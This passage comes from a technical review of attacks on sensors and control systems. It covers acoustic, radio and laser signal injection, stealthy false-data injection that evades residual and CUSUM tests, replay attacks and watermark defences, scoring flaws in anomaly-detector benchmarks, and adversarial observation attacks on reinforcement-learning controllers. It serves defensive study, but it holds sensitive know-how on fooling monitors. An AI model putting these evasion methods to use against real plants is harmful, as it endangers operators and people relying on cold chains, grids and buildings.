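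Sound works over shorter distances than lasers. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) tested it against the motion sensors in various consumer control systems, and Xiao and colleagues give the maximum distance as 7.7 m. *Banshee* (2026) examined the motorised mounts that keep a drone's camera steady. Sound biases the mount's gyroscope, so the controller turns the camera to compensate for a movement that never happened.

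Recent work also addresses two limits of the older radio attacks, metal enclosures and short range. *PowerRadio* (2024), presented at NDSS in 2025, sends interference along the power cable, which already runs into the enclosure, and reports an effect at 15 m. Xiao and colleagues put the equipment cost at $5,000 to $10,000. They also cite a 2022 laser attack on pressure sensors that needed a fixed installation costing more than $10,000.

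Some occupancy sensors detect people from the way their bodies change Wi-Fi signals, and an attacker can imitate those changes. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) did this with a metasurface, a flat panel of small reflectors that a computer can switch individually. They recorded a real event, trained a neural network to predict how each setting of the panel would change the signal, and searched for a sequence of settings that reproduced the recording.

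In one test, the attacker could not see the victim's measurements and had to estimate them with a separate antenna. A classifier trained on genuine recordings still assigned 58% of the imitations to the intended activity, compared with 20% by chance. Kortz and colleagues also made three published methods for measuring breathing on ordinary Wi-Fi devices give false results. The panel alters the radio waves that the system is supposed to measure, so their attack belongs to neither of the two classes.

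### What the attacker needs

Some attacks require more knowledge of the target than others. Once they had located the microphones, Sugawara and colleagues used the same recordings on different products without calibrating them. Radio attacks require more preparation because the attacker has to find the frequency that a particular device responds to. In the incubator tests, the best frequency also shifted as the antenna moved, perhaps because of reflections in the room. An attacker using sound has to know the sensor's resonant frequency.

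Sources differ on how difficult radio injection is. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) emphasises that attackers can use off-the-shelf equipment and don't need specialised knowledge. Xiao and colleagues rate most radio attacks as short-range and most of the equipment as bulky and expensive, often above $10,000. Both can be true, because equipment that anyone can buy may still be impractical for most burglars. The price may fall, since Xiao and colleagues note that laboratory signal generators often do far more than an attack requires and that a phone-sized software radio could replace some of them.

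The main difficulty with lasers is aiming them, because they need a clear line of sight to a small opening. Sugawara and colleagues avoided the need for precise aim by using a modified laser flashlight with a beam wide enough to cover the whole speaker, but this reduced the range to about 10 m. Radio waves depend less on line of sight, and Tu and colleagues used them to shift the incubator's reading through a 15 cm wall.

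Attackers also need a way to tell whether the attack is working. A speaker's lights change when it accepts a command, and a temperature display shows the false reading. Tu and colleagues point out that once an attacker has found suitable settings, they no longer need to watch the display.

Attacks on radar and Wi-Fi sensing also depend on the surroundings. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes an attack with passive reflective tags that falsified a radar's measurements of distance, angle and speed with over 90% accuracy in 20 environments. The attacker had to design the tags in simulation for one motionless scene. Kortz and colleagues likewise assume the attacker can put a panel in the room and that nobody walks through the room during the attack.

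Finally, the attacker usually has to keep sending the signal to maintain the effect. *SenTrojan* (2026) lists this among the limits of outside injection and proposes malicious circuits inside the sensor as a longer-lasting alternative. If a false reading had warmed the cold room to 6.6°C, the air would be back below 5°C ten minutes after the transmitter stopped. Unlike the altered settings in France, physical injection also needs equipment near each site, so it more plausibly threatens one valuable target, such as a vaccine store, than a whole chain of shops.

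### How far the rest of the system helps

Closed-loop control reduces the effect of errors that alternate rapidly. Suppose the cold room's reading switches every minute between 3°C too high and 3°C too low. The compressor speeds up and slows down, but the air temperature changes by only about 0.13°C in either direction. Xiao and colleagues report the same for drones, whose flight controllers do not respond to most oscillations faster than about 5 Hz.

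A constant error is much worse. If the reading is always e degrees too low, the cold room settles at 4 + 0.8 × e °C. With the 3.3°C error from the laboratory refrigerator, the air would be at 6.6°C while the display showed 3.3°C, and an alarm set at 8°C would not sound. Errors can also accumulate. A gyroscope measures how fast something turns, so a false rotation of one degree a second adds up to 60 degrees after a minute unless another sensor corrects it.

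Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one estimate, makes an attack harder because different sensor models usually respond to different interference frequencies. But the same interference can affect several sensors in the same place. Tu and colleagues tested a thermal chamber with two thermometers in different positions, one of them behind a metal panel, and the interference shifted both readings similarly. Interference through a shared power supply can also reach every sensor connected to it.

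An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor, because the fusion algorithms that combine their readings often give more weight to the sensors that seem most certain. If one thermometer had 90% of the weight, an error of 3.3°C in it alone would move the estimate by about 3.0°C. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of self-driving cars in which false satellite positions dominated the position estimate when the car's other sensors were uncertain. Whether comparison with the other readings can expose a false one depends on how many of the others are correct and on which statistical test is used.

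Learned perception, in which a neural network interprets images, sound or other complex data, tolerates some noise. It can also reject crude imitations, as when a speaker-recognition model rejects a replayed voice. That protection was weak in tests by Sugawara and colleagues, who found a synthetic voice that passed for the owner's on all four phones and tablets they tried. An attacker can also use optimisation to find interference that misleads a particular model. Kortz and colleagues' approach could in principle mislead even a perfect model, if the false measurement matches a genuine one closely enough.

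### Defences in the sensor and their costs

Xiao and colleagues rate the overheads of common defences as follows. The ratings are their judgements, not measured costs.

| Defence | Cost to deploy | Effect on normal use | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Better filters | Medium | Medium | High |
| More linear amplifiers | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Randomised output or sampling | Low | Medium | Low |
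| Redundant sensors | High | High | High |

Shielding blocks the signal before it reaches the sensor. An opaque barrier over a microphone can stop straight beams of light while letting sound travel around it. Metal stops radio waves, but equipment needs openings for displays, buttons and ventilation. The incubator had aluminium panels, and Tu and colleagues suspect that the waves entered through its control panel, sensor connections and air holes. A probe that must hang in the air of a cold room is even harder to enclose, and shielding the box does little against interference that enters through the power cable.

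Better filters have to come before the amplifier, because the amplifier rectifies radio interference into an offset that looks like a real temperature. Many existing filters target mains interference at 50 or 60 Hz, far below the frequencies used in the radio attacks. Interference can also enter through the amplifier's output or power supply, so filtering the input alone may not be enough.

Randomised sampling works against aliasing because aliasing depends on regular sampling intervals. In the earlier example, one cycle of the 10,002 Hz wave lasts about a tenth of a millisecond. If the converter shifts each sample by a random amount of up to a tenth of a millisecond, the samples fall at random points in the cycle and the slow 2 Hz wave becomes noise, which averaging can reduce. The change is inexpensive but makes fast measurements somewhat less precise. It doesn't help against rectification,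 which produces a constant offset that is the same whenever the converter samples it.

In active probing, the sensor sends out a signal and checks the response. A thermistor, for example, needs a supply voltage. If the controller switches that voltage off at unpredictable moments, the genuine signal should disappear, and anything that remains must come from somewhere else. Tu and colleagues mention a similar proposal for heart implants to check whether the heart's signals match the expected response to a probe. A lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, can vary its pulses and reject echoes that don't match them.

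Probing requires extra circuitry and interrupts the measurement, which is fine in a cold room but may not be on a drone. It also doesn't suit some sensors, such as the thermocouple, another common type of thermometer, which generates its own voltage and so has no supply to switch off. A related option is to detect the interference directly. Tu and colleagues built a prototype detector from an inexpensive radio receiver and picked up an attack signal 3 m from the transmitter. However, a detector only shows that a reading may be wrong, so the controller still needs a safe way to operate without that reading.

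These defences also work only if the false signal differs physically from a true one. A metasurface returns the sensing system's own radio waves, so checking where the signal came from would probably not expose it. No test of the circuit would expose a pocket of cold air around the thermometer either.

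## When can false sensor data be detected?

A controller can check a reading without examining the sensor by comparing it with what it knows about the rest of the system. For instance, if a cold room's compressor cannot lower the temperature by six degrees in a minute, a reading that shows such a drop must be wrong. Such checks catch carelessly falsified data but miss false data that fit everything else the controller knows.

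### Two tests on the residual

A residual is the difference between a reading and the value that a model of the plant predicted. In the cold room, the model can predict each reading from the last one:

prediction = last reading + 0.02 × (20 − last reading) − 0.8 × d

With a last reading of 4°C and a compressor share d of 0.40, the prediction is 4.00°C. If the thermometer then reads 4.07°C, the residual is 0.07°C. Real residuals are rarely zero, because people open the door and sensors have small errors. Suppose the residuals normally scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, and each minute's residual is independent of the others.

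A threshold test raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a limit of 0.3°C gives a false alarm on 0.27% of readings, or about four a day at one reading a minute. A limit of 0.5°C gives about one false alarm every three years, but it misses more small errors.

A cumulative test, which engineers often call CUSUM, adds up small deviations that persist. To find readings that are too low, it keeps a running total:

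new total = old total − residual − 0.05, never below 0

An alarm sounds when the total passes 1. Subtracting 0.05 each minute pulls the total back towards zero in normal operation. If the residual averages −0.12°C, the total grows by 0.07 a minute and passes 1 after about 15 minutes, even though −0.12°C is well within both limits of the threshold test. By a standard approximation, random scatter alone would set off this alarm about once every three months. A second total with the sign reversed detects readings that are too high.

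### A thermometer that reads 6°C low

If an attacker makes the thermometer read 6°C too low, the fixed rule alone would let the room settle at 8.8°C. Many industrial controllers also keep correcting any remaining error. If the cold room's controller does this, it adjusts the compressor until the display shows exactly 4°C. The air is then at 10°C, and the compressor's share has fallen from 0.40 to 0.25, the share needed to hold the room at that temperature.

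The lower share can expose the attack because it gives a rough second estimate of the temperature. In steady conditions, the air is 0.8 × d / 0.02 degrees colder than the outside, so a share of d = 0.25 implies an air temperature of 20 − 10 = 10°C. The residual also reveals the attack. The model predicts 4 + 0.32 − 0.20 = 4.12°C, but the thermometer reports 4.00°C, so the residual stays at −0.12°C, which the cumulative test detects in about a quarter of an hour.

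All of this assumes that the operator knows the heat leakage. If the leakage coefficient had fallen from 0.02 to 0.0125, the compressor would need a share of 0.0125 × 16 / 0.8 = 0.25 to hold a true 4°C. The reading, the share and the residual would all be the same as in the attack, so no statistical test could tell the two cases apart. A new door seal or a night without customers might reduce leakage in this way.

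A change in the weather may show whether a room is under attack or just well insulated. At 25°C outside, the attacked room needs a share of 0.375 and the well-insulated one needs 0.328. However, an attacker who knows the outdoor temperature could increase the false offset to about 7.9°C that day, making the two cases look the same again. Comparing the room with similar ones elsewhere may help, and a staff member with a hand-held thermometer could settle the question in minutes.

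Detection also depends on how the false reading begins. If the offset appears suddenly, the reading falls from 4°C to −2°C in one minute, and the residual is about −6°C, twenty times the lower limit. After that minute the residual returns to −0.12°C, so the threshold test has only one good chance to detect the attack.

It would miss a drift of 0.01°C a minute, because the residual moves only from −0.01°C to −0.13°C while the error grows to 6°C over ten hours. The cumulative test does better. Ignoring random scatter, its total starts to grow after 200 minutes and passes 1 after 300 minutes, when the error is 3°C and the air is at about 7°C.

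Even the cumulative test can't detect some errors, however long it runs. Suppose the leakage coefficient ordinarily varies between 0.016 and 0.024, depending on how often staff open the door. This shifts the residual by up to 0.004 × 16 = 0.064°C in either direction, so the operator has to set the allowance above 0.064 to avoid a false alarm on every quiet night. A thermometer error of 3.2°C shifts the residual by the same amount. An attacker who lets the error drift to 3°C and holds it there can therefore keep the room at 7°C indefinitely. This is a stealthy attack, a manipulation that keeps the residual within its normal range. A model that counted door openings would probably help more in detecting it than a more elaborate statistical test.

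### False readings that agree with one another

A controller with several sensors can also compare readings taken at the same moment. Electricity companies do this to estimate the state of a grid from its meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* how false readings can pass this comparison.

Let z be the list of m readings and x the list of n unknown quantities, with n no larger than m. A matrix H describes what each meter would show for a given x, and e stands for small random errors:

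z = Hx + e

The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to more accurate meters. In the usual method, weighted least squares, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W contains the weights. The residual is now the vector z − Hx̂, and an alarm sounds if its length exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and on a common scale, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can set the threshold to give any false-alarm rate.

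Now the attacker picks an error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The formula for x̂ turns the addition into (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc, which is simply c, so the estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The estimate has moved by c, and the test gives the same result as before. The false readings are exactly what the meters would have shown if the true state had been x + c.

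For example, suppose the air in the cold room is at 10°C and two thermometers read 10.1 and 9.9. The estimate is 10.0 and the residuals are 0.1 and −0.1. If an attacker subtracts 6 from both readings, they become 4.1 and 3.9, the estimate falls to 4.0, and the residuals are still 0.1 and −0.1. If the attacker can alter only the first reading, the readings are 4.1 and 9.9, the estimate is 7.0, and the residuals change to −2.9 and 2.9.

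Liu and colleagues prove that such an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. Far fewer are often enough, because each meter in a grid depends on only a few of the unknown quantities. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled 10 of them could usually shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

The attacker does have to know H, which changes whenever lines go out of service. Power companies keep H in guarded control centres and many of the meters in protected substations, and experienced staff might notice that something is wrong. A cold room offers less protection because its H consists of two ones and both readings may pass through the same gateway.

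The proof uses a simplified, linear model of the grid. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the finding to the full nonlinear equations of alternating current. They construct false readings that satisfy those equations and show that residual tests may fail to distinguish these readings from normal data.

### Replayed readings and a random signal

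In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and sends them again later, usually to hide something such as a stopped compressor. The recording passes the residual test because the readings were consistent with the physics of the room when the thermometer took them, and the controller responds to them much as it did the first time, so its predictions match. A controller with memory may at first make predictions that differ slightly from the recording, but in a stable control loop the difference shrinks away. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) concludes that the chi-squared test is useless against replay in such a loop.

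Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defense in *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009). *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) explains that the controller adds a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands and checks that the readings respond to it.

In the cold room, the controller could toss a coin every minute to decide whether to add 0.05 to the compressor's share or subtract 0.05 from it. An extra 0.05 cools the air by 0.04°C within a minute. Last night's recording would not show the temperature responding to tonight's coin tosses.

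The echo is smaller than the normal scatter of 0.1°C, so one reading is weak evidence. The controller has to average the deviations from its prediction over many readings, counting each as positive if it goes in the direction the coin toss should have caused and negative otherwise. The average is near 0.04°C for genuine readings and near zero for replayed ones. After 100 minutes, its random error is about 0.1/√100 = 0.01°C, which is small enough to tell the two apart.

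That is too slow if the compressor has stopped, because the air would be at almost 18°C by then. To get an equally clear answer within 14 minutes, when the air reaches 8°C, the controller would have to vary the share by about 0.13. The compressor would then change speed every minute, and the temperature would vary by roughly a quarter of a degree even without an attack. Food can tolerate that variation, but a more delicate process might not. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) derives a general form of this trade-off, in which the guaranteed evidence of replay and the loss of control performance both grow in proportion to the watermark's strength.

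Watermarking mainly shows that the readings are fresh. It doesn't detect the thermometer that reads 6°C low, because subtracting a constant from live readings leaves the echo intact. An attacker who can read the commands, including the random part, could also calculate the right echo and add it to the false readings.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

After an alarm, the controller still needs the true temperature. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when a controller can recover a system's state even though an attacker can make q of its sensors report anything. The result assumes a known linear model without noise and an attacker who keeps to the same sensors.

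Recovery is possible if and only if the readings of the remaining sensors over time still determine the system's state after any 2q sensors are removed. This property is called sparse observability.

The number is 2q because the attacker can make two states look the same. Suppose states A and B would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. In state A, the attacker makes half of those sensors show what they would show in state B. In state B, the attacker makes the other half show what they would show in state A. The controller receives the same data in both cases, so no method can tell which state is real.

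If two thermometers read 4°C and 10°C, either could be right. If three read 10°C, 10°C and 4°C, then either the air is at 10°C and one reading is false, or it is at 4°C and two readings are false. An operator who is confident that at most one is false can conclude that the air is at 10°C. Three or four identical thermometers can therefore tolerate one false reading, and five can tolerate two.

The best general method looks for the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors, but this can take too much computation in a large system. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies between the readings and the estimated state, although it sometimes tolerates fewer false sensors. If three identical thermometers read 10, 10 and 4, this method gives the median, 10, rather than the average, 8.

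The sensors do not have to be identical. A thermometer inside the goods can also count if the operator has an accurate model of how heat moves between the air and the goods, because how fast the goods warm depends on the air temperature.

The result holds only if q stays within the assumed limit. Fawzi and colleagues count a sensor as corrupted if the attacker controls its communication link, so three thermometers that send their readings through one gateway give no protection against an attacker who controls it. The thermal chamber tests showed that radio interference can also shift the readings of two thermometers together.

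An attacker can also heat the air around a sensor without altering any sensor. If a small heater warms the air at the thermometer by 6°C, the controller cools the rest of the room to −2°C, and the vegetables may freeze. As with the pocket of cold air in the first section, no form of authentication can detect this.

For sparse observability, this still counts as one corrupted sensor, and two thermometers elsewhere in the room would outvote it. All three have to be far enough apart that one heater can't warm two of them. But readings from different corners also differ without any tampering, for example when someone opens the door. The detector therefore has to tolerate larger differences, which gives a stealthy attacker more freedom.

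### Learned detectors on a water-treatment plant

A formula is harder to write for a plant than for the cold room, because a plant may have dozens of interacting sensors and valves. Researchers therefore train neural networks on normal data to predict or reconstruct the readings, and treat large errors as signs of an attack. This is still a residual test, with a learned model in place of the formula.

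A common benchmark is SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research. Its 2015 dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 41 attacks, five of which had no physical effect. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on this dataset, including their own, STA-GNN, which learns how the sensors and actuators are related.

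The results below come from measurements of the physical process, split into 10-second windows. The false-positive rate is the share of normal windows that a detector flagged. Hourly figures are based on 360 windows an hour. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged windows that belong to an attack) and recall (the share of attack windows that the detector flagged).

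| Detector | F1 | False-positive rate | False positives an hour | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, an older method | 0.24 | 0.860 | 310 | 33 |
| Autoencoder, a simpler neural network | 0.72 | 0.003 | 1.1 | 5 |
| STA-GNN, threshold chosen for the highest F1 | 0.77 | 0.004 | 1.4 | 15 |
| STA-GNN, threshold set from normal data | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 20 |

F1 is a poor guide to usefulness here. The autoencoder scores almost as well as STA-GNN despite finding only a third as many attacks, because one long attack makes up a large part of the attacked time. Koistinen and colleagues give that share as over 40% in one passage and about 60% in another. The version with the lowest F1 found 20 attacks, the most of any detector with a tolerable false-positive rate. It typically raises a single alert for a short attack, which helps an operator but lowers F1 because nearly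 every window of the attack counts as missed.

Even its false-positive rate is high for daily use. At 0.36 false positives an hour, staff would face more than 3,000 a year, perhaps without a single real attack. Koistinen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that even one false alarm in six months, a rate about a thousand times lower, can be too many for an industrial plant. Some of the false positives came just before or after real attacks and may have been useful, but few would come near an attack in an ordinary year.

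The false alarm rate also rose over time. The detector trained in 2015 raised three to four false alarms an hour on normal data from 2017, probably because the plant's sensors had drifted. Resetting the threshold with the newer data brought the rate back down, but the detector was then ineffective at detecting attacks in the 2019 data.

The detector was particularly weak against slow attacks. It raised no alarm when an attack changed a tank-level reading by a millimetre a second for about six minutes, and it took about 38 minutes to detect another attack on a level sensor. The method that lowers its false-positive rate may contribute to this weakness, because it responds to sudden increases in the prediction error and largely misses gradual ones. An operator worried about drift could also run a cumulative test, which responds mainly to gradual increases, but this would produce more false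 alarms.

### How scoring methods inflate the results

Many published detectors score much higher than these, and the scoring method can account for part of the difference. Under point adjustment, a detector that flags any moment of an attack receives credit for the whole attack. This is reasonable because one alarm may be enough to alert an operator, but it also rewards detectors that raise alarms at random.

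Suppose that 10,000 minutes of data contain one attack lasting 1,000 minutes, and a detector flags 1% of all minutes at random. On average, it flags 10 minutes of the attack and 90 normal ones. Its score depends on what counts as a success:

| Score | Treatment of the attack | Result for the random detector |
|---|---|---|
| Point-wise F1 | Each attacked minute counts separately | 0.02 |
| Composite F-score | Recall counts attacks, precision counts minutes | 0.18 |
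| Point-adjusted F1 | One flagged minute counts as all 1,000 | 0.96 |

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed in theory and in experiments that random scores can rival the best published detectors under point adjustment. *DARTs* (2025), which presents a new detector, still uses point adjustment for all its results, including those on SWaT and on WADI, a related water-distribution benchmark. The composite score described in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives credit for finding an attack but still penalises the 90 false alarms.

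The choice of alarm threshold can also inflate a score. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), which also uses SWaT and WADI, searches for the threshold that gives the highest F1. Calculating F1 requires knowing which moments were attacks, and operators rarely have such a record when they install a detector. In the STA-GNN results, the same model's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.03 when the threshold came from normal data alone.

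Another problem arises when researchers run a detector several times and report only the best run. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, used random detectors to test the scores that have replaced point adjustment. The main test used 250 data series, none from SWaT or WADI, and counted how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single run, this happened on at most 11% of the series for any replacement score.

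With the best of 41 runs, it happened on 98% of the series for affiliation-F1, a score that gives credit for alarms near an anomaly. It happened on about 60% for scores based on the ROC curve, which compares detection rates with false-positive rates, but on only 8% for two of the main scores based on precision and recall. The results differ because a random detector's ROC score varies widely around 0.5 when anomalies are rare, so one of many runs is likely to score well, whereas its precision stays close to the share of the data that is anomalous (a median of 0.34% in these series), however many times it is run.

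Lyu recommends reporting a single run or stating the number of runs. Any of these scores would be less useful to someone choosing a detector for a plant than the number of distinct attacks found, the delay before each alarm and the number of false alarms per week. Koistinen and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed did not explicitly report the number of distinct attacks found.

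## How do false observations mislead a learned controller?

An undetected false reading does harm only through the command it leads to. A small error in the reading changes the command only slightly under the cold room's fixed rule, but may change it greatly under a learned policy. An attacker can search for errors that have this effect.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning describes control in four terms. The state is the true condition of the plant, an action is what the controller does, a reward is a number that scores each step, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the controller observes. Training adjusts the policy to maximize long-run reward. Later rewards usually count a little less, so a reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

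In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), for example, the reward falls with the power used and with every degree a room is outside 20–26°C. The office controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) issues a command every five minutes. Its inputs include the weather and, for each of seven zones, the temperature, the number of people and their activity.

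Some of these policies have already run real equipment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes one that controlled a building for a two-month cooling season. It improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

The attacks below leave a trained policy unchanged and alter only the observations it receives. Falsified rewards can corrupt the policy during training, and a badly chosen reward can cause problems without any attacker.

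### The worst possible adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the standard formulation. For each true state s, a set B(s) contains the observations that the attacker may present instead, typically all those in which no input is off by more than a limit ε. The attacker picks an observation ŝ from B(s), the policy chooses its action from ŝ, and the plant moves on from the true state s. The lowest long-run reward V(s) that the attacker can force then satisfies

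V(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of r + γ × V(s′)

where r is the reward for this step and s′ is the next state. The attacker has to consider both terms. An error that costs little now may still be the worst choice if it takes the plant to a state where later errors cost more.

If the policy is fixed, finding these errors is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker treats the policy and the plant as a single environment, supplies false observations as its actions, and receives −r as its reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, therefore train the adversary with the same kind of algorithm that trained the policy. This doesn't require access to the policy's internals, but it does require running the policy many times, which an attacker would probably do on a copy in a simulator.

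### What an error of 0.3°C can do in the cold room

Let x be the number of degrees by which the air is above 4°C, and e the number by which the thermometer reads too low. With the cold room's fixed rule,

new x = 0.9 × x + 0.08 × e

If the error e never exceeds 0.3°C, it adds at most 0.024°C each minute, while a tenth of the existing deviation disappears. If the temperature starts at 4°C, the deviation x can therefore never exceed 0.024 / 0.1 = 0.24°C, whatever sequence of errors the attacker chooses. A controller that keeps correcting until the display shows 4°C would settle 0.3°C off. Planning the sequence gains the attacker almost nothing against an ordinary thermostat, so spoiling food takes an error of several degrees.

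A learned policy can lack this protection for several reasons, one of which is that errors in its many inputs can add up. Suppose a policy responds to the thermometer exactly as the fixed rule does but also uses ten other inputs, such as humidity and forecast temperatures, each of which changes the compressor's share d by 0.05 per unit. If the attacker alters every input by 0.3 in the harmful direction, the ten others lower d by 10 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the thermometer lowers it by 0.03. The room then settles at 5.4°C, a deviation six times as large as before.

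Another reason is that the boundaries between a policy's decisions can be irregular, especially for conditions that were rare in training. Suppose that on quiet nights the policy follows the fixed rule, except that it switches the compressor off for readings between 4.2 and 4.4°C. If the air starts at 4°C, an attacker can make it warm to 4.94°C by reporting 4.3, 4.3 and 4.4°C in successive minutes, each within 0.3°C of the true temperature. By repeating this, the attacker can keep the room between about 4.7 and 5.0°C. The first false reading is too high, which would have made the fixed rule cool the room more, so it is not obvious in advance whether high or low false readings will do harm.

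A policy with a long horizon also makes decisions whose effects appear much later. Suppose it cools the room to 1°C before a ten-minute defrost, but only if the temperature reading beforehand is above 3.8°C. With this cooling, the room is at 4.5°C when the defrost ends. If an error of 0.3°C makes a true 4.0°C read as 3.7°C, the policy skips the cooling and the room ends at 6.9°C.

Controllers without neural networks can also have this weakness. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Its policy is an exact table with no network, and without interference it always reaches the goal. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one square made it repeatedly walk into a trap.

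### One-step, learned and timed attacks

In a one-step attack, the attacker considers only the present moment. The attacker searches for the permitted error that most changes the policy's action, or that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. The search commonly uses the network's gradient, which shows how the output changes with each input.

An attack that always pushes the agent away from its usual action can miss the worst outcome because it doesn't plan. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a grid in which the best and worst routes pass through the same square and turn right there, so pushing the agent off the best route also pushes it off the worst one.

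A learned attack takes later steps into account. In the 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot scored 5,687 without an attack. Random errors of up to 0.15 per input lowered its score only to 5,261. A one-step attack with the same limit lowered it to 1,759, and the learned attack lowered it to −872 because the robot moved in the wrong direction. A policy that tolerates ordinary sensor noise can still fail against errors chosen by an attacker, so passing a test with random noise is weak evidence that it is secure.

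The effect of false observations also depends on the physical system being controlled. An upright pendulum amplifies errors, whereas a cold room's temperature tends to settle. Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, trained an adversary against a controller that balances a simulated pendulum upright on a cart. The adversary could falsify one angle measurement by the equivalent of about one degree. It had little effect in its first 1,900 or so attempts, but then learned to degrade the controller's performance severely.

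A timed attack interferes only when a mistake would do serious harm, which leaves fewer false readings for a detector to find. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) trigger attacks when the estimated future reward is low, for instance because a robot is about to fall. In the cold room, the attacker would falsify only the reading before a defrost.

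Qiaoben and colleagues show that good timing alone doesn't guarantee the worst outcome either. Their attack first trains a policy to do as badly as possible in the environment, then chooses errors that make the victim imitate that policy.

### Tests on batteries, grids and buildings

In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked a policy that charges and discharges a house battery. The house is simulated using data from real homes in California. The policy has 31 inputs and chooses among 20 actions. Without an attack, it reduces electricity consumption to 0.88 times what the house would use without the policy.

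An attacker who could read the policy's parameters and alter its inputs changed about 99% of its actions. But consumption rose only to 0.91 or 0.93, depending on the attack, because a slightly different charging rate does little harm. Forcing the worst action at every step raised consumption to 3.27. That attack shifted temperature readings by several degrees at a time, which anyone looking at them would notice.

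The new attack in the study is designed to make the policy discharge when it should charge, and vice versa, without targeting a particular rate. With most inputs altered by up to 5% of their range, a policy that could choose any charging rate used 1.24 times as much electricity as the house without the controller. The policy with 20 actions used 0.96 times as much.

Broda-Milian and colleagues then reduced the limit to 3% and left some inputs unaltered. As a set, the false readings passed a statistical comparison with the true ones. Consumption still rose by 8.5 percentage points for the policy with a continuous range of rates, but by only 2.5 points for the one with 20 actions. The false readings differed from the true ones in how much they changed from hour to hour, but the researchers found this by comparing the two sets, and an operator under attack would not have the true readings.

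An attacker without access to the parameters can record the policy's inputs and actions, train an imitation and use it to calculate the errors. This requires larger errors. Errors of about 13% of the range cancelled the savings of the policy with 20 actions, and errors of about 6% cancelled those of the policy with continuous actions.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tested attacks on a learned controller for a simulated power grid with 20 solar installations. The attacks added errors of up to 0.1 to the controller's observations. A one-step attack lowered the reward more than an attack that refined its errors over several steps, but the refined attack caused many more voltage violations with errors less than half as large. Average reward is therefore an incomplete measure of harm, and an operator should also count how often the grid leaves its safe range.

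An attacker can also use reinforcement learning against a building whose own controller isn't learned. *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattacharya, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) simulates an intruder who first has to break into devices such as cameras and smart thermostats. The intruder then takes control of a temperature sensor and falsifies its readings so that the ventilation system sends badly conditioned air into a room. The learning algorithm plans the whole sequence to cause as much discomfort as possible.

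The battery, grid and building attacks were all simulated, and the trial in the real building did not include an attack. Farsi and Atlam (2026), in *Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Regulation-Aware Internet of Things Systems*, report more than 30% less security degradation under attack, but they tested security decisions on intrusion-detection datasets, not control of a physical plant. On real equipment, delays and safety limits might weaken an attack, but ordinary disturbances might help hide it.

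Attackers may need less information than these tests assume. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker prepares using only recordings of the task being done safely, which may come from a different controller. During the attack, the attacker still has to read and alter the live observations.

### Training against an adversary

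Simply adding false observations to training, an obvious defence, can ruin the policy. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated hopping robot in half of its training steps, its score without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers the explanation that errors compound from step to step, so a strong attack can make the task impossible and leave the policy nothing to learn from, while training against a weak attack produces little robustness.

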